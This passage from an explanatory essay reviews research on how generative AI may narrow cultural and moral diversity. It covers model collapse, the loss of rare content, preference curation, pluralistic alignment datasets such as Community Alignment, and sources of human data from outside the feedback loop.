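Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy acted as an authority that summarized their opinions and sent the summary back to them. On all four questions tested, opinions converged near one extreme. However, the agents had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence that could correct them. Using copies of one model may also have exaggerated the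 agreement.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a year of conversations from a site offering access to OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, from broad topics to specific ones. Their main measure of diversity is about 1 when randomly chosen concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are identical. It covers only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion, so it concerns values rather than aesthetic taste.

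On the main measure, diversity fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at all three version changes that could be examined, when a new version of a model, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. This did not hold on every alternative measure. Among the most active 1% of users, all six ways of measuring diversity pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

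Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version of the chatbot may be better at certain tasks, which could change what people use it for without changing their beliefs. Chat messages also don't directly measure people's moral views.

### How rare things disappear from a model

Generated works can enter training data directly as well as through people's beliefs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. This is the deterioration of generative models that repeatedly train on generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several competing definitions, from any increase in error to the invention of things absent from the real data. The definition most relevant to culture is the loss of rare cases.

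Suppose that 1% of songs contain yodelling. If a new model trains on 100 songs drawn at random, there is a 37% chance that none contain yodelling, and a model trained without it is unlikely to bring it back. With 1,000 songs, the chance falls to 0.004%, so large datasets make such losses rare. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) examines a simple model of this kind, in which the number of rounds until only one variant remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. It concludes that total collapse currently poses virtually no threat, though rare cases would disappear sooner.

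More data reduces random error more easily than it reduces bias. Even with a large dataset, a weak bias builds up from one round of training to the next, as it does when pictures are repeatedly copied from copies. Post-training can create such a bias toward familiar outputs. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that small languages, dialects and rare cultural forms are most at risk because they are already uncommon in the data.

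*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside the original human data instead of replacing it. Researchers dispute whether this is always enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists even when human and generated data are mixed, and suggests that models may need fresh human data in each round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable with generated data alone, but that a high enough proportion of real data keeps models stable.

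The proportion matters because a style can remain in an archive while new material reduces its share. If ten of 1,000 human recordings are yodelling songs, and a biased model adds 9,000 songs with no yodelling, the ten remain but their share drops from 1% to 0.1%.

People also choose which generated works to keep or share. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if a model retrains only on outputs selected by one reward, the average reward reaches its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues show in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) that selecting by several different preferences can prevent this. In their setup, each selection uses one preference with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. If the preferences are distinct enough, the outputs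 ranked highest by the first end up as about a fraction q of what the model generates.

Minority tastes are harder to preserve when tastes overlap, as they ordinarily do. The same model can be applied to genres A and B, with each listener 1.5 times as likely to pick a given song from their preferred genre as one from the other (the ratio of 90% to 60%). If half of listeners prefer A, A settles at half of the model's output. If 45% prefer A, it settles at 25%. If 40% or fewer prefer A, it eventually disappears.

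Falahati and colleagues' experiment with small images in ten categories shows a similar pattern. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and software selected 2,500 for retraining, with each simulated preference favouring one category, such as aeroplanes. Their entropy figures convert to these effective numbers of categories:

| Preferences that selected the images | Effective number of categories |
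|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, weighted 30% and 70% | 1.0 |
| Two, weighted 40% and 60% | 2.2 |
| Two, weighted equally | 3.0 |
| Five, weighted equally | 5.4 |

A preference that accounted for 30% of the selections had almost no effect on variety. These were artificial preferences for types of picture, not human tastes or moral values, but the result suggests that a minority's favourites can disappear even when the pooled data includes that minority.

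### What private requests can reveal

Personalized media could also provide better evidence about minority tastes than shared media do. Suppose that 2% of listeners would rate a mix of polka and jazz ten out of ten and everyone else would rate it three. Its average rating would be 3.14, so it would rank below a song that everyone rates six. But on a service with ten million users, the 2% are 200,000 people. If they can ask a generator for jazz polka, their requests reveal a taste that can't be seen in the average and that they couldn't express by choosing from a catalogue of hits.

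The benefit depends on keeping people's differences in the data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward models that together reflect the full spread of judgements. If 60% of people prefer x to y, about 60% of the models should score x higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, explains that a system can then use different reward models at different times, which preserves variety across the population and may be especially useful in creative work.

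Other methods model individual people's preferences. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns the main ways in which people's preferences differ, without needing to know who gave which answer, then adjusts a system to a particular user. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model discuss an AI agent's behaviour with each person, then used the conversation to predict that person's judgements. In studies with 30 participants, this was 9–12% more accurate than a similar method without the discussion. A conversation can capture reasons that clicks don't reveal, but Kanwal and Tran's third axiom implies that it may also help form the preferences it records.

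Giving each person a separate model suits taste better than moral values. Two people who disagree about music can each have their own song, but if they disagree about whether an AI system may deceive a third person, and each gets a system that follows their own view, one of those systems could still deceive that person.

### Asking people about answers that differ

People can reveal a preference only if the options differ in a way they care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but can choose only between an apple and a banana. The paper shows that data on values has this problem because AI answers are similar to one another.

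Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers, three of which differed in the values they expressed. Some sets of answers contrasted traditional and religious values with secular ones, and others contrasted security with self-expression. People within each country varied widely. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

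When the models wrote four answers to a request independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one that stressed security 30% of the time. Raters can't show a preference for answers that are missing from the set they see. Asking one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

Models fine-tuned on independently written answers to favour a particular value beat the original model at expressing it only slightly more often than chance, while those fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers won about 70–90% of the time. An AI judge replaced human raters in this test, so the results show what models can learn from varied options rather than how accurately they would learn from people.

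Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people rated the same answers, so the dataset has the shared items that private media lack. The median participant had 26 conversations, which is enough to learn something about individuals too.

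The dataset records which chatbot answers people prefer, which is an imperfect guide to their moral convictions. Someone who isn't religious might choose a religious reply about grief because it is warmer. The dataset also doesn't measure taste in music or film. A similar dataset for taste would need songs or stories that differ as much as people's tastes do, including some that today's models rarely produce.

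### Records from outside the loop

Researchers can also compare what a system has inferred with data it didn't influence. *DPR* (2023), a paper on feedback loops in recommender systems, counts random recommendations and surveys as sources unaffected by the loop. Records from before generative media are another source, such as the Facebook profiles from 2007 to 2012 that Matz and colleagues used. These profiles show what people followed before they could ask a language model for advice.

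Radio, advertising and charts shaped even the choices people made without AI. Those choices also go out of date. A system that treated the tastes of 2012 as permanently correct would miss later changes in taste, as would one that served only a person's initial preferences. Data on old choices is more useful as a record of tastes at a particular time, to compare with later ones.

New human data is harder to obtain than it used to be. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that the annotations researchers buy from online workers now include generated text. Schaeffer and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to collect human metaphors. Ratings of finished works may be less vulnerable than written answers if researchers can watch people listen or read, but watching them costs more.

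A service could collect some of this data by reserving 1% of its recommendations for songs drawn at random from a shared, varied set. Someone who hears 50 songs a day would hear one of these every two days on average, so a million such listeners would supply 500,000 responses a day. These responses would show current tastes without the bias from unequal exposure. Researchers would still need earlier records or a group of people who hadn't used the service to find out whether it had changed those tastes.
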